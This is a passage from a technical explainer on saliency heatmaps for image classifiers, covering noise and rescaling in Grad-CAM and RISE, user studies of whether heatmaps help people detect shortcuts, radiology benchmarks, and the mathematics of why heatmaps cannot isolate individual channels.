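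Part of this noise is avoidable. RISE divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, 4,000 out of 8,000, instead of the actual number. By chance, one pixel may be visible in 4,060 masks and another in 3,940. If the network returns 1 for every masked picture, no region matters, but these pixels get values of 1.015 and 0.985. Rescaling the heatmap can then make one pixel bright and the other dark. Dividing by the actual number of masks that show each pixel would give both a value of 1.

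The earlier example with five sheep, any one of which is enough for the class, shows how much this can matter. Each sheep exceeds the background by only 0.031. For masks of zeros and ones, the standard error of a background pixel is:

| Number of masks | Standard error, expected count | Standard error, actual count |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| 2,000 | 0.022 | 0.006 |
| 8,000 | 0.011 | 0.003 |
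| 32,000 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

With 500 masks and the usual formula, the noise in a RISE map is larger than the signal. With 8,000, the signal is almost three times the standard error, but a map has dozens of cells, and some will deviate by twice the standard error by chance. Neighbouring pixels share most of their masks, so the noise appears as soft patches about the size of a cell, which look much like real evidence. The noise comes from sampling the masks, so using a newer network doesn't remove it. A simple check is to make a second map with new masks and distrust any patch that appears in only one of them.

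### Rescaling each map to its own range

Without the small constant in its denominator, the rescaling formula that Lucas and colleagues give is:

$$L_{\text{shown}}=\frac{L-\min(L)}{\max(L)-\min(L)}$$

Suppose the same network produces these two Grad-CAM maps for one photograph, the first for "tiger cat" and the second for "zebra":

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.1\\0.1&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

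Every value in the first map is ten times the corresponding value in the second, but the displayed maps are identical. If these are also the CAM values, their mean is the class score. The scores are then 1.75 and 0.175, which makes "tiger cat" almost five times as probable as "zebra". A user who sees only the colours would think the network had equally strong evidence for both.

The same happens with RISE. A map ranging from 0.40 to 0.90 and one ranging from 0.40 to 0.45 both fill the whole colour scale. Sampling noise of 0.005 is a hundredth of the first map's range but a tenth of the second's, so the weaker map also looks more speckled.

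Subtracting a map's minimum and then dividing by the new maximum can make evenly spread evidence look concentrated. A map with the values 5, 4.9, 4.9 and 4.8 becomes 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, as if the last cell contributed nothing. Viering and colleagues divide by the maximum without subtracting the minimum, which would give 1, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.96. This preserves the proportions within a map but still removes a tenfold difference in scale between two maps.

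The remedy needs no extra computation. Maps for different classes can share one scale if they come from the same network, layer and method. With a shared scale, the "zebra" map in the example would reach only a tenth of the maximum brightness. A single map can appear beside the class probability and a colour bar with the original values. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of the CAM family, recommends that studies report what a map explains, where its evidence comes from, how the method assigns importance, how the researchers tested it, how much computation it needs and what its limits are. Reporting the range of values before rescaling would also help.

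## Do heatmaps help people find out what a model relies on?

Even a faithful heatmap is useful only if the viewer draws the right conclusion from it. Researchers test this by giving people heatmaps and a task, such as predicting how the model will classify a new photograph. The results depend heavily on the task. Heatmaps have helped people discover that a classifier relies on the background, but have not helped them understand why it confuses two similar animals.

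### The first experiments with Grad-CAM

When they introduced Grad-CAM, Selvaraju and colleagues ran two experiments with crowd workers. Both used the sharper Guided Grad-CAM images, not the plain heatmap.

In one experiment, 43 people looked at visualisations of photographs that each contained objects from exactly two classes, and said which class each visualisation was for. They were right 61.23 percent of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44 percent with guided backpropagation alone. Guessing would be right half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM beat chance by only about 11 percentage points.

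In the other study, 54 workers compared VGG-16 with the less accurate AlexNet. For photographs that both networks had classified correctly, they saw one visualisation from each and rated which network seemed more reliable. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour VGG-16, the average was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. So people could identify the better network from the visualisations, but most of the effect was present with guided backpropagation alone. The ratings also don't show what people thought either network relied on.

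An experiment with a classifier of doctors and nurses addresses that question more directly. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on the top 250 image search results for each profession. It did well on other search results but reached only 82 percent accuracy on the test photographs. Grad-CAM highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network misclassified several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The search results turned out to be skewed, with men in 78 percent of the doctor pictures and women in 93 percent of the nurse pictures.

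The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training pictures, kept the number of pictures per class the same and retrained the network. Grad-CAM then highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves, and accuracy rose to 90 percent on what they call a more balanced test set.

The heatmaps plausibly led the researchers to the fault, but nobody tried to find it without them. Someone looking through the misclassified women and men might also have found it. The rise in accuracy is evidence for rebalancing the data, not for the heatmaps. It is also unclear whether both percentages come from the same test set.

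### Predicting what the model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, measured understanding more directly. They reasoned that someone who knows which rule a classifier follows should be able to predict its answers, including the wrong ones. They recruited 1,150 crowd workers for three tasks, each with two classes. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, heatmaps. They then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without heatmaps.

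Colin and colleagues define a heatmap method's utility as the accuracy of participants who saw its heatmaps divided by the accuracy of a group that never saw heatmaps. A utility of 1 means the heatmaps made no difference. The accuracies below are averages over the three rounds.

| Task | Likely cue | Accuracy without heatmaps | Accuracy with Grad-CAM | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | Background, such as snow or grass | 62% | 82% | 1.34 |
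| Leaves of two plant families | Details such as veins and leaf edges | 75% | 83% | 1.10 |
| Kit fox or red fox | Unknown | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |

Only the husky result is statistically significant for Grad-CAM. It is strong evidence that heatmaps can teach people about a shortcut, because the researchers balanced right and wrong answers so that knowing the animals would not help. Another group saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the photograph independently of the classifier. These heatmaps had a utility of 0.95 on this task, so the benefit did not come merely from looking at highlighted pictures.

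On the leaves, three methods based on pixel gradients were significantly better than no heatmap, but their utilities, 1.11 to 1.13, were only slightly higher than Grad-CAM's. On the foxes, none of the six methods helped. With about 30 people per group, we can't conclude from Grad-CAM's utility of 0.90 that it did harm, but a benefit as large as the one for huskies is unlikely.

Colin and colleagues did not test RISE, but they tested Occlusion, the older masking method. Its utilities were 1.22, 1.10 and 0.92, much the same pattern as Grad-CAM's.

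### Finding a shortcut nobody has mentioned

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether people would reject a faulty model. They made classifiers rely on a spurious cue (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) by adding it to the training pictures of one class. 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned only some of them about possible spurious cues.

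Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. SmoothGrad is a heatmap that averages pixel gradients over noisy copies of the photograph. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. The remaining method lists the training pictures that most influenced the prediction. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
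|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had received a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. People who saw SmoothGrad, whether warned or not, gave the model without the fault a median rating of 4 and the faulty model a median of 3, which suggests that they doubted the faulty model but did not reject it.

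SmoothGrad had a utility of 1.20 in the husky test, so the two studies seem to disagree, but they tested different tasks. People can predict that a classifier will label a husky on snow "wolf" just by noticing a pattern, but to reject the classifier they must also recognise that the pattern is a fault.

The study did not include Grad-CAM, so its results apply to Grad-CAM only by analogy. But one of the obstacles applies to every heatmap. If a model relies on a hospital tag, a heatmap can highlight the tag only in a scan that has one, and a user who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to choose such a scan. In measurements without participants, Adebayo and colleagues also found that pixel-gradient maps often highlighted the tag even for models that did not use it.

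*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to measure how well an explanation method does this. Such a score could show that an explanation contains the necessary information, but the ratings above give some reason to doubt that a person would notice it.

### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

People also use heatmaps to judge whether a particular prediction is correct. For *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies, some of them on Grad-CAM, with 50 crowd workers each. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird with a heatmap for the predicted species and decided whether the prediction was right. They didn't see the name of the species, so they couldn't rely on their knowledge of birds. They accepted 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the wrong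 ones. On ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8 and 55.2 percent.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations create trust even in wrong predictions. Participants did trust wrong predictions, but there was no group without heatmaps, so we can't tell whether the heatmaps caused that trust. Such a group would have had nothing to base its answers on, because the species names were hidden too. Some participants may simply have tended to agree.

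A harder task avoids this problem. Participants saw a heatmap for each of four possible classes and chose either the class they thought was correct or the one they thought the model had predicted. Guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Photographs | Model's prediction | Participants found the correct class | Participants found the predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Right | 71.2% | 69.2% |
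| Birds | Wrong | 26.4% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | Right | 51.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet | Wrong | 30.0% | 35.6% |

In HIVE, when the model was wrong about a bird, people did no better than chance at finding the correct species, but they found the model's choice more than half the time. We would expect this from a reasonably faithful method, because a heatmap for a wrong prediction shows the evidence for that prediction, which can look convincing. HIVE is therefore good evidence that people can't rely on Grad-CAM to catch errors, but weaker evidence about whether they can learn what the model relies on.

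*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on fine scales, which gives unreliable answers. It is aimed mainly at HIVE's tests of models that compare parts of a picture with learned examples. The criticism hardly affects the task of choosing between four heatmaps, because that task has a right answer.

### Heatmaps and radiologists

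Doctors are among the intended users of heatmaps. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of findings on chest X-rays, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings to show how closely experts agree. Grad-CAM performed best overall among the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference was on average 24 percent lower than the three radiologists' overlap. The brightest point of its heatmap also hit the finding 29 percent less often than the point those radiologists chose.

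The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. For lung lesions, Grad-CAM's overlap was 76 percent lower than the radiologists'. Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on two findings, atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung) and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid).

The network was very good at detecting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, yet Grad-CAM's brightest point lay on the device in only 36 percent of cases. Either the network recognised the devices by something around them, or the heatmap highlighted the wrong place. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which from this comparison. It measures localisation, and no doctor used the heatmaps to make a decision.

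In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, a 2026 study, three radiologists assessed 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heatmaps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent, and their reading time fell by about a quarter. This is encouraging, but the heatmaps always came second, so part of the gain may come from already knowing the scans. A group that read the scans twice without heatmaps would show how large that part is. Heatmaps can also improve diagnoses without giving doctors any insight into the model, simply by directing their eyes to a tumour.

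Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier also from 2026, and rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average. All 100 maps came from correctly classified X-rays, where plausible maps are most likely. The reviewers noticed heat on artefacts in 9 percent of the maps. This is arguably the more useful result, because each case is something to investigate.

### What recent studies ask people to do

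Many newer user studies test whether people can read a heatmap or whether they like it. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) repeats the oldest task, naming the object a heatmap is for, on a larger scale. Its 200 participants saw heatmaps for pictures with at least two objects. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 participants named an object from a heatmap and a masked picture, then chose the clearest heatmap.

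Other studies measure agreement or trust. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), people marked the parts of an artwork that matched a term such as "Virgin Mary" and then ranked seven heatmaps, including ones from Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Score-CAM. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether pixel-gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification.

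A heatmap that highlights the horse could do well in all four studies even if the classifier recognises horses by a watermark, because people would name the right object, find the map clear, agree with it and trust the classifier. These studies therefore don't overturn the mixed results of Colin and colleagues or the negative ones of Adebayo and colleagues. Those older results come from image classifiers, and we don't yet know how far they apply to current multimodal models.

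### Cues with their own place in the picture

The experiments suggest that a heatmap helps when the suspected cue occupies its own part of the image, as the snow behind a husky does. It helps much less when the cue is the object's texture, colour or shape, because the same region lights up whichever of these the model uses.

Suppose the red foxes in a set of training pictures have small, dark ears and stand on grass, while the kit foxes have large, pale ears and stand on sand. Three classifiers have each learned a different cue, and all of them classify an ordinary photograph of a red fox correctly. The table shows what a faithful heatmap would highlight and what happens when somebody edits the photograph.

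| Classifier relies on | Bright region | Answer after making the ears pale | Answer after replacing grass with sand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear size | Ears | Red fox | Red fox |
| Ear colour | Ears | Kit fox | Red fox |
| Background | Grass | Red fox | Kit fox |

The heatmap identifies the classifier that relies on the background, but it is the same for the other two, which use the size and the colour of the ears. If a participant in Colin and colleagues' experiment saw a fox with small, pale ears, they could not predict the answer just from knowing that the ears matter. The classifier that uses size would answer "red fox", and the one that uses colour would answer "kit fox".

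Colin and colleagues looked for this pattern in their own data by measuring, for each method and task, how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more similar, and similarity was high for every method on the fox task. Faithfulness, as measured by the deletion test, did not predict usefulness. The correlation with similarity supports the explanation, but it rests on only three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

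In his thesis, Fel, who worked on that study, also considers whether the models may be at fault because they don't reason as people do. He therefore trained networks to imitate human explanations as well as to classify correctly. If a network relied on the features people expect, they could more easily guess the cue from its location, but the heatmap would still show only the location.

The heatmap for the doctor and nurse classifier could also show whether the network relied on faces and hair or on coats and stethoscopes, because these are in different places in the picture. It could not show what about the face or hair mattered. The researchers inferred from the network's errors and the skewed training pictures that it was gender.

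Users can miss a cue even when it occupies a definite region of the image. If a model relies on a blurred background, a user who sees heat there may not think of blur as the reason. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the pixel-gradient methods were poor at indicating reliance on blur at all.

A finer heatmap can separate cues that share a cell of a coarse grid, such as the veins and the edge of a leaf. It would not show whether the classifier relies on the size or the colour of the foxes' ears, because both occupy the same pixels. RISE cannot show this either, because hiding the ears removes both. To find out, the user has to change one and keep the other, for example by recolouring the ears, or use methods that show what a channel represents.

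## Why can a heatmap not be traced back to single channels or class directions?

A fox's ears look equally bright in a heatmap whether the classifier uses their size or their colour. The two cues may activate different channels, so a user might hope to learn more from one channel at a time. Isolating a channel can mean three things:

- Locating a channel means showing where in the photograph it responds.
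- Intervening on a channel means changing its activations while the other channels in the layer stay fixed, and recording what happens to the output.
- Rendering a channel means producing an image, with three colour planes, of what it carries.

All three also apply to a classifier direction. One can show where the activations match a class's weights, move the activations along the weight vector, or try to turn the vector into an image. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) similarly distinguish where a concept is present from how the prediction responds when its presence varies.

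### 2,048 numbers become one

At each grid position, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations, one per channel. If $a_{ij}$ is the vector of these activations and $w^c$ the weight vector of the class, the CAM value at that position is:

$$M_c(i,j)=\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}=w^c\cdot a_{ij}$$

This is an inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. It reduces 2,048 numbers to one at each position, and 100,352 numbers to 49 over the whole grid. The rest of this argument follows from the formula, not from an experiment.

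A change in the activations has no effect on the map if it is orthogonal to the weights, meaning that its inner product with them is zero. In the three-channel example, with weights of 1, 0.5 and −1, the top left cell has activations of 4, 2 and 0 and a CAM value of 5. Activations of 5, 2 and 1 or of 3, 4 and 0 would also give 5. With 2,048 channels, there are 2,047 independent directions at every position in which the activations can change without affecting the map. Many of these changes could never come from a real photograph, but the map can't show which of the possible ones occurred.

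Quite different channels can also produce the same map. Suppose a network has only two channels, with weights of 1 and −1:

$$1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}-1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

The three-channel network produces the same map. After Grad-CAM's ReLU, the first of the two channels alone would produce it.

Two networks can even agree on every photograph and still have different channels. Suppose a developer replaces the first channel of the three-channel network with the sum of the first two, and changes the weight of the second from 0.5 to −0.5:

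$$1\cdot(A^1+A^2)-0.5\cdot A^2-1\cdot A^3=1\cdot A^1+0.5\cdot A^2-1\cdot A^3$$

The two sides are equal at every position in every photograph. If the developer adjusts the weights of the other classes in the same way, all scores and probabilities also stay the same. CAM and RISE therefore produce the same maps for both networks. But the second channel has a positive weight in one network and a negative weight in the other, so these maps cannot show whether it counts for or against the class.

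Maps for many classes contain more information than a single map, because each class has its own weights. Without the ReLU, the maps for all 1,000 ImageNet classes give 1,000 inner products per position, which is still too few to determine 2,048 activations in general. The 1,000 maps could be enough for ResNet-18, a smaller network with only 512 channels in its last layer. But the calculation requires the weights, and anyone who has them can normally read the channels directly.

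This argument also applies to Grad-CAM's successors. HiResCAM and LayerCAM use a different weight vector at each position, but they still reduce the activations there to one inner product.

### The same probabilities with a different map

A classifier direction has an additional problem, which is that the probabilities do not determine it uniquely. Suppose somebody adds the same vector v to the weights of every class. All class scores then change by the same amount, so every probability stays the same for every photograph. The CAM map for each class does change:

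$$M'_c(i,j)=\sum_k(w_k^c+v_k)A^k_{ij}=M_c(i,j)+\sum_k v_kA^k_{ij}$$

In the three-channel network, let v be 0 for the first two channels and 2 for the third. The third weight rises from −1 to 1:

$$\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right cell was the only evidence against the class, and now it is almost as bright as the top left one. The network still makes the same predictions with the same confidence.

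Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, make a general version of this argument. Adding the same function of the photograph to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but can change the scores' gradients arbitrarily. They conclude that individual class scores are "meaningless on their own". They mainly discuss pixel gradients, but they name Grad-CAM among the methods that rely on individual scores. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, confirmed that such an addition can radically change Grad-CAM's maps without changing any of the probabilities.

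It is less clear how much this matters if nobody alters the network on purpose. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two training runs could produce models with the same outputs but very different score gradients. However, Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, provide evidence that ordinary networks don't have a large shift of this kind. They computed Grad-CAM with the class score replaced by its difference from the mean score of all other classes. Across 5,000 ImageNet photographs, the mean squared difference from the standard Grad-CAM map was below 0.001 on each of four networks, with all maps scaled from 0 to 1.

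The result is informative because their contrast cancels the shift. Let $\bar w$ be the average weight vector of all C classes. Subtracting the mean of the other classes' vectors gives:

$$w^c-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c'\neq c}w^{c'}=\frac{C}{C-1}\,(w^c-\bar w)$$

Adding v to every class also adds v to the average, so the difference on the right doesn't change. If the map for this difference looks like the ordinary map, the average vector must contribute very little to the ordinary map.

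Training probably explains this. For each photograph, plain gradient descent on the usual loss changes each class's weights in proportion to the gap between the class's target and its probability. The targets and the probabilities each add up to one, so the changes cancel out across classes. Training therefore leaves the average vector near its small random starting value, and the common practice of shrinking all weights slightly at each step reduces it further. With other training procedures, the changes may not cancel exactly.

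Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why score gradients look so orderly in practice if they could be arbitrary. They hypothesized that a class score partly reflects how typical the photograph is of its class, not only how the class differs from others. When they trained networks to model the images in this way, gradients became more structured and explanatory, and when they did the opposite, gradients became less so. In one experiment the extra training reduced accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 percent, so more orderly gradients did not mean better classification. If they are right, a map for one score can highlight features typical of a fox even if those features don't help to tell a red fox from a kit fox.

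### Maps for one class against another

Comparing two classes avoids the shift problem, because adding v to both vectors leaves their difference unchanged. It can also give a map very different from Grad-CAM's. When Piland and colleagues compared the predicted class with its strongest rival instead of the average one, the mean squared difference from Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 was 0.086, or a typical difference of about 0.29 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

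Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, use such comparisons for classes that look alike. Their example is the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, two blue birds that differ mainly in the colour of their wings. The ordinary maps for the two species are nearly identical, because the blue body raises both scores. Finer-CAM subtracts the weights of the similar class d before it adds up the channels:

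$$\alpha_k^{c,d}=\alpha_k^c-\gamma\,\alpha_k^d$$

The number γ sets the strength of the comparison. The classifier already contains weights for the second species, so the comparison doesn't require a photograph of it.

One can't get the same result by subtracting two finished heatmaps. Suppose the three-channel network has a second class with weights of 1, 0 and −2. Its CAM map has 4 at the top left, −6 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. With γ = 1, the weights of the difference are 0, 0.5 and 1:

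$$\text{difference of weights: }\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{difference of finished maps: }\begin{pmatrix}5&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right cell is the best evidence for the first class over the second, because it lowers the second class's score much more than the first's. The ReLU sets this cell to zero in both finished maps, so the difference between the maps is also zero there.

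By default, Finer-CAM uses γ = 0.6 and averages over the three most similar classes. A γ of 0.6 leaves 40 percent of any shared vector v in the weights, so the map is fully independent of the shift only when γ = 1.

Zhang and colleagues masked the brightest 5 percent of pixels and measured how much more the probability of the target class fell than that of the most similar class. On images of 525 bird species, the figure rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM. The improvement is small, and the test measures the same contrast that Finer-CAM builds into its weights. The result is reasonable evidence that Finer-CAM finds somewhat more distinctive regions, but not that it shows what is distinctive about them.

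Starting from the class probability is another way to include the other classes. As *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) notes, this produces a weighted contrast. The chain rule gives the weights:

$$\frac{\partial P_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}=P_c\sum_{c'\neq c}P_{c'}\left(\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}-\frac{\partial S_{c'}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right)$$

Each competing class counts in proportion to its probability, and any shift shared by all classes cancels. However, the gradient vanishes when the network is very confident.

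All of these methods locate a difference between two or more classifier directions. They still take one inner product per position, so the many-to-one argument also applies to them.

### Hiding pixels changes many channels at once

CAM methods read the channel activations and then combine them, whereas RISE, a masking method, masks pixels and never reads the activations. Receptive fields in the last layer of ResNet-50 are so wide that blacking out a single block of 32 by 32 pixels can change all 2,048 channels. RISE never varies one channel while keeping the others fixed.

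For each masked photograph, RISE stores only one number per class. In the earlier example of a striped cat, the tiger cat score was 3.10, with weights of 1.5 for ears and 2.0 for stripes. Suppose one mask lowers the pooled ears channel from 0.8 to 0.4, and another lowers the stripes channel from 1.0 to 0.7. The score falls to 2.50 both times. A program that records only this score can't distinguish the two cases, and more masks add more sums of the same kind.

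The location of the mask may help identify the affected channel, because hiding an ear is more likely to affect the ears channel, but this is a guess based on what a person sees in the picture. It doesn't work if ears and stripes overlap, or if a channel responds to something without an obvious name.

### Aiming a heatmap at one channel

So far the target has been a class, but the user does not have to choose a class or add up the channels. A heatmap can therefore locate a single channel.

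The simplest way is to show the terms of the CAM sum separately. In the three-channel example they are:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

Each map shows where one channel responds and how much it adds to the class score there. ResNet-50 has 2,048 such maps for each photograph and class, and a program can compute them all in a single forward pass. A person could look at, for example, the 20 maps with the largest contributions, but these may account for only part of the score.

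Grad-CAM can also start from a channel. Selvaraju and colleagues write that the target could be "any differentiable activation". Suppose the target is the pooled value $F_m$ of a channel m, and the map uses the same layer. Raising an activation in channel m by a small amount raises $F_m$ by 1/Z of that amount, where Z is the number of grid positions, and changing any other channel has no effect on it. The weight is therefore 1/Z for channel m and zero for the rest:

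$$L^{m}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{1}{Z}A^m\Big)=\frac{1}{Z}A^m$$

After rescaling, this is the channel's own grid, so the backward pass has added nothing to the forward pass. A more interesting choice is to start from a channel in the last stage and draw the map at an earlier layer. The map then shows on a finer grid where the evidence for that channel lies, but it adds up the earlier layer's channels. In ResNet-50, the map for one channel of the last stage would combine 1,024 channels of the fourth stage.

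Petsiuk and colleagues define RISE for any function that returns one number for a masked photograph. If that number is the pooled value of channel k, the heatmap $R_k$ shows which pixels, when visible, go with a high value of the channel. This map improves on the channel's grid because it tests which pixels affect the channel, whereas a grid cell can depend on pixels far outside the block it covers. But reading the channel requires access to the network's internals, which RISE otherwise doesn't need.

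### How RISE's channel maps add up to a class map

The class score of a pooled network is a weighted sum of the pooled channels plus a constant $b_c$, and this is true for every masked photograph. RISE takes an average over masks, and the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. It follows that:

$$R_{S_c}(\lambda)=\sum_k w_k^c R_k(\lambda)+b_c$$

Here $R_{S_c}$ is RISE's map for the class score. It has the same structure as a CAM map, with RISE's channel maps in place of the grids. One set of 8,000 runs is enough for all 2,048 channel maps and every class. The constant is the same at every pixel and disappears when the program rescales the map. (This is exact if RISE divides by the actual number of masks that show each pixel.)

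The formula can give a pixel the same value for different combinations of channel values. Suppose that, over the masks that leave a certain pixel visible, the ears, stripes and jowls channels have average values of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. With the tiger cat weights of 1.5, 2.0 and −1.0, the pixel's value is 2.2. Averages of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.1 also give 2.2. A user could tell the two cases apart from the channel maps, but not from the class map alone.

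The usual version of RISE records probabilities, for which the formula doesn't hold. Suppose there are only two classes and a pixel is visible in two masks. If the first class's score exceeds the second's by 2 under both masks, the first class's probability is 88 percent under both. If the lead is 0 under one mask and 4 under the other, the probabilities are 50 and 98 percent, which average 74. The average lead is 2 in both cases, so the channel maps' weighted difference is the same, but the probability maps differ.

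Recording class scores therefore gives an exact sum but brings back the problem of the shift, while recording probabilities avoids the shift but destroys the sum. A user can have both advantages by recording the logarithm of the ratio of two classes' probabilities:

$$\ln\frac{P_c}{P_d}=S_c-S_d$$

The shift cancels in the difference, which is still a weighted sum of pooled channels. RISE's map for this quantity is exactly $\sum_k(w_k^c-w_k^d)R_k$ plus a constant. Computing this map doesn't require access to the network's internals, as long as the model returns both probabilities with enough digits. This follows from the formulas and is not evidence that people would find such maps more useful.

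### Switching off one channel at a time

Ablation-CAM is the clearest case of intervention in the CAM family. Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, remove each channel in turn to find its importance for the class. *Cluster-CAM* (2023) gives the weight as:

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{S_c-S_{c,k}}{S_c}$$

$S_{c,k}$ is the class score after the program has set channel k to zero. In the three-channel example, the score is 1.25 and the drops are 1, 1 and −0.75. Dividing the drops by the score gives the weights 0.8, 0.8 and −0.6. These weights measure how much the score depends on each channel, and a program could print them as a list. Ablation-CAM instead multiplies each channel by its weight and adds the products into one coarse map. The top left cell of the map is 4.8, but the map does not show that 3.2 of this came from the first channel and 1.6 from the second.

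In a pooled network, the ablation list adds nothing to what a user could calculate from the activations and weights. In VGG-16, where several layers follow the channels, ablation can reveal more. But if either of two channels is enough to keep the score high, the score stays high when they are removed one at a time. Occlusion fails in the same way when a photograph shows two dogs, because covering one leaves the other visible.

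*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) also runs the network once for each channel, but it masks the photograph instead of changing the channel, so it does not intervene on channels in the sense used here.

More recent methods still merge channels in the end. ADAPT-CAM, by Sahar and colleagues, ranks channels and so gives some channel-level information, but its finished map combines hundreds of them. The method changes only the weights in its own sum, not the activations in the network.

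### A location is not a picture of the channel

The table applies the three kinds of access to a single channel.

| What the program computes | Locating | Intervening | Rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM or Grad-CAM map for a class | Only the sum of all channels | No | No |
| One term of the CAM sum | Yes | No | No |
| Grad-CAM aimed at a pooled channel of the same layer | Yes | No | No |
| Ablation-CAM | Only the sum of all channels | Yes, to find the weights | No |
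| RISE map for a class | No | No | No |
| RISE map aimed at a channel | Yes | No | No |

A CAM map before the ReLU locates a classifier direction, because it shows exactly how well the activations at each position match the class's weights. Ablation-CAM does not intervene on a classifier direction, because it removes channels one by one instead of moving all of them along the weight vector.

The last column is the same in every row because each method outputs one number per location. Suppose channel 17 responds to orange fur and channel 18 to stripes, and both are active in the same cells on a cat's flank. Their grids of 49 activations can be identical, and so can their heatmaps. The two channels differ in how the earlier layers compute them from the pixels, but the grids don't include that information.

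Multiplying the photograph by a channel's heatmap produces an image whose colours and textures come from the photograph. The heatmap only determines how bright they are, so the image is not a rendering of the channel. Channels 17 and 18 would yield the same picture of an orange, striped flank. Guided Grad-CAM does include an image computed from the network, but that image comes from guided backpropagation, not from the heatmap.

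Heatmaps can therefore isolate a channel when the goal is to locate it, and partly when the goal is to intervene on it, but not when the goal is to render it. Shu has good grounds for writing that foreground maps do not show how the classifier combines the content of its channels. Shu's adjoint inversion is meant to show this by carrying a channel's activations back through the earlier layers to the pixels.

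### A channel need not stand for one concept

Even a perfectly isolated channel might not correspond to anything a person would recognise. According to the linear representation hypothesis, which Doumanoglou and colleagues adopt, networks often represent a concept such as "sky" as a direction across many channels, so one channel can contribute to several concepts.

Suppose a layer has two channels. Sky raises both by the same amount, while a boat raises only the first. A patch with sky of strength 2 has activations of (2, 2), one with a boat of strength 3 has (3, 0), and one with both has (5, 2). The first channel is active in all three patches, so its heatmap would mix sky and boats. Measuring the boat alone requires subtracting the second channel from the first, which gives 0, 3 and 3.

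In this example, the direction for reading a concept, which Doumanoglou and colleagues call the decoding direction, differs from the direction for changing it, which they call the encoding direction.

| Concept | Decoding direction (to locate it) | Encoding direction (to intervene on it) |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
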